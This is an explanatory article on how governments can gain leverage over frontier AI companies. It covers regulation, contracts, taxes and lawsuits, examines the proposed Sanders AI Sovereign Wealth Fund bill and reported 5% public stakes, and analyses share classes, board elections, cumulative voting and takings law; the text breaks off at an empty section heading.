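# Government leverage over AI companies: board seats, regulation, contracts, taxes and lawsuits

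## What leverage over an AI company means

Governments influence AI companies much as they influence other large businesses. They regulate the companies, buy from them, tax them and sue them, and in some countries and industries they also appoint board members. In 2026 American politicians and some company heads proposed public stakes in frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the proposals included voting rights and board seats. By then the US government was already changing what these companies released and sold, without owning a share in them.

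Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it next month, but officials want it to wait until outside experts have tested whether the model helps people break into computer networks. Congress could pass a law that bans the release of untested models and fines companies that break it. The Pentagon could write into its next contract that it buys only from companies that test first. A higher tax on revenue from untested models would make an early release less profitable. A state attorney general could sue over harm from an earlier model and offer to settle if the company agrees to test the next one. A public official on the company's board could vote to delay the release.

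Leverage over a company is the ability to make it act differently by changing the consequences of its decisions or who makes them. The law, the contract, the tax and the lawsuit all change the consequences of an early release for the company, while the board seat changes who decides on the release.

In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models offline during a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, as 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

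A large threat can fail if a company's managers doubt they will have to pay the penalty. Suppose that releasing a model now is worth $500 million more to the company than waiting, and that the penalty for doing so is $2 billion. If managers think they have a one in five chance of paying, the expected cost is $400 million and they release. If they think the chance is one in three, the expected cost is about $670 million and they wait. Real managers don't calculate this neatly, and they also worry about their reputations, but a government that rarely carries out its threats will still need to make larger ones to get the same effect.

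### Authority, ownership and informal influence

A person can have legal authority, the right to command, without having much leverage. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that three days later, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in the company, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within the week, and all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

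Ownership is a claim on a company's profits, usually with votes attached. The votes give an owner leverage inside the company, but some owners have no votes. A government can also have informal influence, which means that an official makes a request the company is afraid to refuse. Even without a threat, managers often comply because they know the same government buys their products and can open an investigation.

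AI companies also have leverage over governments. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power as the ability of a state or an AI company to "influence, constrain, or enable" what the other does, and lists examples in both directions. A company can threaten to move to a country with weaker rules. It can keep the details of its models secret, making the models hard for officials to monitor. It can also become so important to a country's economy that officials hesitate to act against it.

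### Four questions to ask of any instrument

The instruments differ enough that it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What does refusal cost the company?
2. What does using the instrument cost the government?
3. How precisely does it target the conduct that the government wants to change?
4. Can a court review it?

How much refusing a government demand hurts a company depends as much on its finances as on the size of the penalty. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in the fall of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share-sale documents. A $10 million fine would take less than 0.01% of that. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills that large needs new products to sell, so an order delaying a release for several months could hurt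 it far more than most fines.

Carrying out a threat also hurts the government. An agency that stops buying from a company loses the company's products, and its staff must find a substitute. If managers think carrying out a threat would hurt the government badly, they will doubt that anyone will do it, which lowers the probability in the calculation above.

A general tax is an imprecise form of leverage. A flat tax on profits takes the same share of a company's earnings whether or not it tests its models, so it gives the company little reason to test. A regulation is more precise because it can specify the test and the deadline. Ending all of a company's government business over one disputed contract term is very imprecise, since it also punishes work that nobody had complained about.

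Court review slows governments down, because a company can ask a judge to strike down a regulation or a fine, and the case may take years. Officials may therefore prefer a private request, which leaves a judge little to examine. But an official can use leverage that courts don't review to punish a critic as easily as to push for safer models.

### Shares, directors and duties

Judging a board seat by these questions requires some company law. A company divides its ownership into shares. An ordinary share carries a claim on part of the profits and one vote at shareholders' meetings, but a company may issue classes of shares with different rights, so that one class has ten votes a share and another has none. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures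 from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Shareholders normally elect the board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the senior managers, known as officers, approves the budget, and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the company. Officers run the business from day to day and decide most product releases, unless the board reserves that decision for itself. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which fund young companies, try to reduce their risk by insisting on board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra privileges.

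Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the governing norm is to maximize shareholders' wealth, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. Under that norm, directors should put profit ahead of safety when the two conflict. In practice they have more freedom, because under the business judgment rule courts seldom overturn a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would probably be legally protected, though its investors might be furious.

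OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

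McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the public benefit corporation form does little by itself to stop a company from pursuing profit and treating its public purpose as a pretext. Delaware also lets only shareholders sue over a failure to balance the two, so officials who disliked the result could not ordinarily use this duty against the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein put more hope in arrangements that change who picks the board.

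### Who elects the boards now

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Investors bought about 1.13 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) but got almost no say in how the company is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through its single Class T share. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but generally no votes.

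A government could therefore buy every Class A share on the market and still not choose a single director. Lichtenberg describes an exception in which a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, so its votes split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The Class F share also disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

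The Trust has less control than its majority suggests. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that the trustees elect their own successors and hold no equity. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them. The Trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats as of early October, four of them the Trust's, one of which had been empty since May. That left the Trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break ties.

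A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock. (This stock is called Class N, the same name as an Anthropic class that carries almost no votes.) The *November update* from the critics' group Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation has less power to remove directors, because it shares that power with others.

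The two boards also have nearly the same members. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. It describes this overlap as a conflict of interest, and the overlap does mean that the nonprofit's directors are mostly supervising themselves. In July 2026 the company added the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to its board, with a stock market listing possible in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

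State officials have already changed who can stop a model's release at OpenAI, and on what grounds, without taking a board seat. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced two conditions of the company's restructuring that directly affect release decisions. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.

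The other two companies have more conventional arrangements. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose shareholders elect one board for the whole group. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered Class A shares to the public that May. SpaceX's shareholders elect the board, and Musk has long held most of the votes.

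### Former officials on boards

None of these arrangements includes a government director, meaning a voting board member whom a public authority appoints or nominates, but several include former government officials. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, had joined in the reshuffle after Altman's return. At Anthropic, Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration, sits on the board, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is a trustee.

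The companies or their own governing bodies picked all of these people, so they don't answer to the government. If the White House wanted OpenAI to delay a model, Nakasone could vote either way, and no official could replace him for it. Former officials bring expertise and an understanding of how agencies make decisions. They also have useful contacts in Washington, which may be part of why companies choose them.

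Paul Christiano is a less clear-cut case. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (凤凰网, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*, 2026), joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. California's agreement with OpenAI had required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board, but it left OpenAI to fill the seat. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behavior they can verify, which is sensible advice when any respected person sits on a board.

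McDonnell and Rozenshtein would go further and let regulators appoint one or a few directors. Public board seats also came up in the debate over the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026.

### Soft nationalization

Some writers on AI policy expect government control over AI companies to grow step by step, which they call soft nationalization. Unlike in a full nationalization, where the state acquires the company, private owners keep their shares while officials gain more and more say over what the company builds, whom it sells to and who runs it. The early steps look like ordinary oversight, such as a duty to report large training runs, or inspectors who work permanently on site, as they do at American nuclear power plants. Later steps reach into management. When the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and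 Freddie Mac in 2008, for example, it replaced their chief executives, though private investors still held shares in both.

One reason to expect the soft version is that adding a contract condition costs the government much less than taking over a company. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million Anthropic shares make up about 5% of the company, so at $83 a share Anthropic is worth roughly $1.4 trillion, around a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

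The term "soft nationalization" covers both a reporting duty and the dismissal of a chief executive, so the label gives little indication of how much control the government has gained. The size of the government's shareholding is not a reliable guide either. A government that owns almost none of a company can use a golden share, a special share that lets its holder veto specified decisions, to block a sale that an ordinary shareholder with a tenth of the votes could not block.

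## The proposals for public shares and board seats

The Sanders bill grew out of a proposal by two tax law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 law review article, they argued that every company that owns generative AI should pay a one-time stock tax, which a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. They wanted to compensate the public for the copyrighted work and personal data that companies had used to train their models. They also expected AI to displace workers, reproduce discrimination and concentrate wealth. They thought public shares would help with all of this because shares bring profits and usually votes.

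A stock tax reaches some companies and investors that other taxes miss. Technology companies often lose money for years, and a company that makes no profit pays no income tax. But even a company with no spare cash can issue shares. Foreign investors would also bear part of the cost. The United States would struggle to tax Saudi Arabia's state-owned investment fund on its American holdings, but if an AI company issues new shares to the American public, the fund's stake shrinks along with other existing shareholders' stakes.

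Bearer-Friend and Polcz described three forms the payment could take. In the simplest, the public receives the same mix of shares that the company already has. This would be easy for companies, but the public would get more control at some of them than at others, and would also own part of businesses unrelated to AI. In the second, a company moves its AI business into a subsidiary and pays in the subsidiary's shares. The public's stake would then cover only the AI business, but the parent company might shift profits elsewhere, and there would be no outside investors with the same shares to object. In the third, Congress designs a new kind of share, with terms such as a board seat, votes or a right to profits. Only this form could guarantee the public a board seat at every company, whatever the company's existing share structure.

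The article left the tax rate to politicians but ruled out a controlling interest. The tax therefore had to be a one-time payment, because even at 5% a year, the public would own more than half of a company after 14 years.

Someone would also have to manage the shares. The government could give them to citizens, who would see the benefit clearly, but people with a few shares each seldom influence a company. A public fund with an appointed or elected board could vote the shares as a block. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted such a fund to borrow against its shares if it needed cash, rather than sell them and lose the votes. They compared it to American public pension funds, which hold $5.3 trillion in assets and already press companies to change their conduct.

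Bearer-Friend and Polcz accepted that the tax would slow AI development, because investors would put less money into companies that had to give away part of their equity, and the public's representatives might delay some products. They thought the harms of AI outweighed this drawback, although they also called any forecast of the effect on investment speculative.

### Which companies would pay under the Sanders bill

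Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, credited Sanders with taking up their framework. Their article had not specified a rate, but they had ruled out a controlling interest. Sanders's bill comes close to one, since it would give the public half of each company.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business. Four activities count:

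- running AI data centers
- making the chips and computers that go into them
- making or researching advanced robotics
- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train.

The $200 million threshold is low for an industry where single data centers cost billions, although Sanders presents the plan as a tax on the largest AI companies. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), pointed out that the tax would apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate of the fund's value depends on this breadth. Half of Anthropic at its November share price and half of OpenAI at $852 billion come to about $1.1 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chipmakers, cloud providers and other large technology companies.

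The tax would also apply in full once a company crossed the threshold, so a company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of itself. A startup nearing the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a company that had already paid. Splitting in two wouldn't avoid the tax, because the bill adds together the revenue of companies under common control. A company that moved its headquarters overseas would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in the United States. These rules wouldn't cover a company with substantial business in its new home country.

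Companies that also run non-AI businesses would have to separate the AI business within 90 days. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would oversee the separation. The new AI company could not run any other business, lend to one or own shares in one. It also could not share a director with any organization outside the AI industry.

Ninety days is very little time to split a company such as Amazon, where the same data centers serve AI developers, ordinary websites and Amazon's own shops. The bill is unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One clause postpones the tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it on the separated business at the deadline, when that business might not exist yet.

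Read literally, the ban on shared directors would force the heads of Nubank and BNY off OpenAI's board. It would also break up the overlap between that board and the OpenAI Foundation's, which critics might welcome, but the company would lose most of its directors within three months.

### Two hundred shares where there were one hundred

The public would receive newly issued shares, so existing shareholders would keep the shares they own. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a center-right policy institute, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. If the company issues 50 new shares to the public, the public owns 50 of 150, or a third. The company would have to issue 100 to give the public half.

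| New shares for every 100 old ones | Public's stake | What remains of a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 60% | 4% |

The company receives no money for these shares, so issuing them doesn't make it more valuable. If it is worth $1,000 before the tax, each of its 100 shares is worth $10. Afterwards it is still worth about $1,000 but has 200 shares, worth about $5 each. The old shareholders have lost about $500 between them, as if each had given up half of their shares.

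A company would owe the public more shares whenever it issued new ones, including shares it gave employees as pay, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. For each new share it sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the public. Suppose the $1,000 company raises $100 to build a data center. It is then worth $1,100, and the public's half is worth $550, up from $500. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $100 they paid, which leaves $450 for the earlier private shareholders, who had $500.

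So for every $100 a company raised by selling shares, its existing private owners would lose $50. This may matter more to AI companies than the initial tax, which they would pay only once. Companies such as Anthropic, which has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, need enormous amounts of outside money. The bill would push them to borrow instead of selling shares, because loans don't trigger the tax. Heavy borrowing makes a company more likely to fail if its revenue falls short of expectations.

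A company that underpaid would face a penalty based on a 60% rate. As the table shows, reaching 60% takes 150 new shares, which would give the public a majority of a company with only one class of stock. The penalty for failing to file a tax return is $1 million, a negligible amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The commission

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's approval, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Apart from the chair and vice-chair, each seat would have a focus: labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

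The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving. But the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a president might be able to remove a commissioner over a disputed vote despite the bill's wording.

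The commission would have to manage the fund to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank them, so the commissioners would have a lot of discretion when the goals conflict. For example, delaying the release of a model that experts thought might help people build weapons would promote public safety, but it would work against financial solvency if it left the company short of money.

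Another clause forbids the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. This is a sensible protection against a government-run cartel, since the same body would hold half of every large AI company. But it could hinder safety measures. If the commission voted for the same three-month testing period at OpenAI and Anthropic, an opponent could argue that it had coordinated their release dates. A regulation that required the same testing period for every AI company wouldn't have this problem.

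### Seats or only votes

Accounts of the bill differ on whether the public would get board seats. Two weeks before Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced it, Fortune (2026) reported that the plan would include board representation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it "guarantees board seats". In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office mentioned only voting shares, which the commission could use to block harmful decisions and push for better ones.

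The U.S. Senate text falls between these accounts. It sets no number of seats, but it requires the commission to choose representatives for each company's board and use the fund's votes to elect as many of them as its shares allow. The commission would be guaranteed its votes, while the number of seats it won would depend on each company's voting rules.

At Alphabet, the fund would probably do well. The bill requires each company to issue new shares in every class it has, in the same proportions, so Alphabet would have to issue matching shares with ten votes each. The founders' majority would shrink to little more than a quarter of the votes, and the fund would hold half. (The separation rule complicates this, since the fund would own part of only the AI business.)

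The bill is harder to apply to Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses a Class T share to elect most of the board. Anthropic would have to issue an identical share to the fund, even though its charter provides for only one. The fund and the Trust would then have equal votes in electing most of the board, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. The fund would also get a matching Class F share, giving it an equal vote with the founders in electing the remaining directors.

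Under the bill, the fund's directors would have to advance the commission's five goals. They could do so even when this conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for it. These provisions would override the fiduciary duties that directors ordinarily owe under state law, including at public benefit corporations. Without them, a director who voted to delay a profitable model would have to defend the vote as good for the company.

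Parts of the bill are carelessly drafted. It bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from serving as a commissioner, but a later clause requires the commission to publish reports on what each commissioner "serving on the board of directors" has done. That clause was presumably meant to refer to the fund's representatives.

### Can the fund sell its shares?

The bill allows the fund to pay out 5% of its average market value each year, minus administrative costs. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, in line with Sanders's promise of more than $1,000. Congress would have to approve the spending and could put the money into health care, education or housing instead of sending checks.

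The fund would also need $350 billion in cash, but at first it would own only shares. Companies could provide the cash by paying dividends, but they would have to pay their private shareholders at the same rate. If the public's half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, the whole industry is worth $14 trillion, and the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their value. Large American technology companies generally pay dividends far below that rate, and many AI companies prefer to spend everything they have on computing power.

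Selling shares would raise the money more easily. Bearer-Friend and Polcz seem to have changed their minds about this. They opposed trading the shares in their article, but in their 2026 post they suggest that the fund could sell some regularly and keep its influence. The bill's only rule on sales is that payouts may not *require* the fund to sell shares. It doesn't forbid the commission from choosing to sell. It doesn't expressly authorize sales either, although the commission's general power to manage the fund might be enough.

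Regular sales would weaken the fund's influence more than the post implies. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to fund the public's $1,000 checks, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. Even the first sale would matter, because a shareholder needs at least half the votes to be sure of blocking a proposal that requires a majority.

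In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, critics who share the senator's alarm about AI wealth think there are better ways to achieve his aims than taking stock, though they don't completely oppose it. If the main aim is to raise money for the public, a cash tax would avoid the choice between paying people and keeping shareholder votes.

### Altman's 5% and Trump's partnership

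Sam Altman was promoting a smaller public stake well before Sanders introduced the bill. He first pitched the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* in Tom's Hardware. OpenAI then proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper in April 2026. Soon after Sanders announced his plan, Altman met him privately, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Altman agreed in principle with some public ownership but not a 50% stake.

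The Financial Times then reported in July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Under the plan, every leading American AI developer would put 5% of its shares into one fund, modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. If OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed, the fund would hold about $113 billion, and a 5% annual payout would be about $17 a person.

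Axios described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). None of these reports mentions a board seat. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would rarely decide a shareholder vote by itself, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any negotiated shares to carry no votes.

President Trump has spoken favorably of the idea but given few details. On June 5, 2026, he suggested that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public" and promised to look into it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Trump had ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the administration had not set one up by that June. He was discussing voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders proposed a compulsory tax,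 according to Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so officials could raise a lot of money without asking for control. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

As far as public records show, neither approach has moved much since the summer. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for Congress dated August 28, found that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. The Sanders bill (S. 4825) went to the Senate Finance Committee, and in August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed only one sponsor. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. As of December 2026,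 it has only a few weeks left to pass. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### A tax or a taking

Even if Congress passed the bill, companies or their shareholders would almost certainly challenge it in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, but not when it collects a tax. If a court did not accept that the bill imposes a tax, the government would have to pay roughly $7 trillion for the shares, about as much as it spends in a year.

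Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that Sanders' plan is plainly a taking. He reasons that shares are private property, and a government that takes half of someone's property still owes compensation for that half. The Supreme Court has required compensation for far less. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, it found a taking where New York had made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for cable television equipment.

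Somin also thinks calling the plan a "tax" changes nothing. If it did, the government could take over a house and call the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. An ordinary tax takes part of a property's income or value and leaves the owner in charge. Sanders openly wants public control of the companies as well.

Somin wrote this on June 5, before Sanders published the text. The text weakens the comparison with the house, because shareholders would keep every share they own. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares doesn't confiscate the old ones but "simply dilutes their value", and taxes routinely reduce the value of property. A court might not give this argument much weight, since the old shareholders would end up with half of the votes and half of the value either way.

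Bearer-Friend and Polcz's main reply is that governments may collect taxes in kind, meaning in goods instead of money. They rely on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in oyster shells. The state put the shells back into the Chesapeake Bay for new oysters to grow on. The Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares are too.

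The oyster case shows that a tax need not be paid in cash, but one oyster shell is much like another. Some courts and scholars distinguish taxes from takings by whether the government demands something fungible, meaning interchangeable, as dollars are. A demand for a specific and irreplaceable asset looks more like a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that this distinction is the biggest hurdle for their proposal, and that no court has decided whether publicly traded shares are fungible enough.

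Ordinary Anthropic shares might pass, because anyone can buy them on the stock market at a public price. A second Class T share almost certainly wouldn't, because nobody trades Class T shares and their only value is the power to choose directors. OpenAI's shares aren't on the stock market yet. The bill would take shares of every class, including some of the least interchangeable property these companies have.

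Another difficulty is that the Sanders bill never states the tax in dollars. A company owes half of itself, whatever that is worth. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a government that seizes and sells property to collect a tax may not keep more than the amount due. Under the bill, a court would have no separate debt to compare with what the government took. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see this as the largest open constitutional question about taxes in kind.

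Other features of the bill support Sanders's case that it imposes a tax rather than a taking. A taking typically singles out one owner, whereas a tax applies to everyone who meets a general description, and the bill covers every company with enough AI revenue. The proceeds would also pay for the general welfare, as tax money normally does. Opponents could still argue that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on companies clustered in a few states. To avoid this, the bill is written as an excise tax, a tax on an activity, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their version resembles a property tax in its economic effect.

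The bill is legally weak largely because it is designed to control companies. A low-rate stock tax paid in ordinary traded shares would be much like a cash tax. Each feature that helps the public win board seats, such as the 50% rate and the demand for special voting shares, makes the bill less like one.

Voluntary stakes largely avoid the taking problem, because a company can give its shares away. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, questions how voluntary such a deal would be when federal agencies have so much power over the company. A company might hand over 5% of its shares because it feared what would happen to its next model if it refused.

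### Which approach invites more corruption

Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a different objection to voluntary deals, which they described in a 2026 post as AI companies "bribing Trump to stall regulation". They reason that nobody gives away tens of billions of dollars for nothing, and that Americans may never learn what the government promised in return. Officials would negotiate the terms in private, and this administration or the next could cancel the deal without consulting the public, but a law would apply the same published terms to every company.

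The timing gives the charge some support. News of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favor. But Altman had already been pitching a stake for more than a year, and none of these reports identifies anything the administration gave OpenAI in exchange.

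Somin thinks compulsory ownership would make cronyism worse. Companies now make money by pleasing customers, but if officials held half the votes, companies would gain more by pleasing officials. Somin asks the senator's supporters whether they want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. That is a fair question about this bill, because if it had become law in 2026, Trump would have appointed all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by two Republican leaders.

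The bill's safeguards, which are stricter than any known from the voluntary talks, would help to some extent. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the rules on shareholdings and later jobs would make it harder for commissioners to enrich themselves. But the commission could still use its votes to favor the governing party's friends, and a half stake in every large AI company would give it many opportunities to do so.

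In a footnote about Trump's data center ventures, Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote in their 2025 article that the risk of corruption was much greater when a government put a lot of money into particular companies than when it held small stakes spread evenly across an industry. By that standard, a deal with OpenAI alone would be risky, because officials would profit when OpenAI beat its rivals. The Sanders bill treats companies evenly, but its stakes are large. The reported plan for every leading developer to give 5% to a single fund comes closest to small, evenly spread stakes, provided that Congress sets the terms in public and the other developers agree to take part.

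## What a government director could and could not do

How many board seats a public stake would bring depends on how the company elects its directors. Under Delaware's default rules, set out in the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share carries one vote for every open seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. If nine seats are open, a shareholder with 100 shares can cast 100 votes for each of nine candidates, but not 900 votes for one of them. A shareholder with more than half of the votes can therefore fill the whole board, while one with 49% may not fill any seats.

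Holding exactly half of the votes would not normally give the government half of the board seats, although Latitude Media described Sanders's plan as giving it equal representation on each company's board. If all the other shareholders united behind rival candidates, the election would end in a tie, and the existing directors would stay until someone won. More likely, some small shareholders wouldn't vote, and the government would win all nine seats.

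### Cumulative voting

A company's charter, its founding document, can provide for cumulative voting instead. Shareholders then have the same total number of votes but may cast them all for one candidate. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 214* explains that this lets large minority shareholders win seats they could not win under the default rule. A shareholder needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes to guarantee *k* seats on a board of *n*, according to The Business Professor's *Straight and Cumulative Voting*. On a nine-member board, each seat takes a little over a tenth of the votes.

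Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, the government owns 101 of them, and nine board seats are open. The government has 909 votes, nine per share, and gives them all to one candidate. The holders of the other 899 shares have 8,091 votes. To keep the government's candidate out, they would have to give at least 910 votes to each of nine rivals, which takes 8,190 votes, 99 more than they have. If the government owned exactly 100 shares, its candidate would get 900 votes and the other shareholders could give 900 to each of their nine, so all ten candidates would tie.

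The table shows how many seats on a nine-member board a shareholder can be sure of winning if everyone votes and all the other shareholders act together.

| Share of votes | Default voting | Cumulative voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0, with a tie for the last seat |
| Just over 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0, with a tie for all nine | 4, with a tie for a fifth |
| Just over 50% | 9 | 5 |

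Under cumulative voting, a 5% stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would guarantee a seat only on a board of 20 or more. Many companies elect only a third of their directors each year, which makes a seat harder to win. On a nine-member board, electing three directors at a time instead of all nine raises the share of votes needed for one seat from a tenth to a quarter, so a shareholder with 15% could no longer count on winning any. Few large American companies use cumulative voting.

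Shares with extra votes change the result again. In a company with 100 shares, the founders might hold ten that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founders would then own a tenth of the company but have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. A government that owned 50 of the ordinary shares, half of the company, would have 26% of the votes. It could elect two of nine directors under cumulative voting and none under the default rule.

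### Seats by special right

A government could also negotiate for a seat directly. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a charter can give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. A court opinion on Justia describes such an arrangement at the company EMAK, where one investor, Crown, held all the shares of a class that elected two directors, plus a third if the board grew beyond eight. Crown had 27.6% of the votes on most other matters, which might have won it no seats under default voting.

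This kind of seat is also more secure. Shareholders can usually remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason, but when one class elects a director, only that class can remove that director without a reason. The charter can also give a director more or less than one vote.

A contract with the company offers weaker protection, because it may only let a shareholder nominate a candidate, who still has to win the election. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, 2024) describes a Delaware ruling that upheld a shareholder's right to nominate candidates but rejected the company's promise to recommend them to other shareholders. Delaware amended its law later that year to let companies make more promises of this sort.

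### What a director can do

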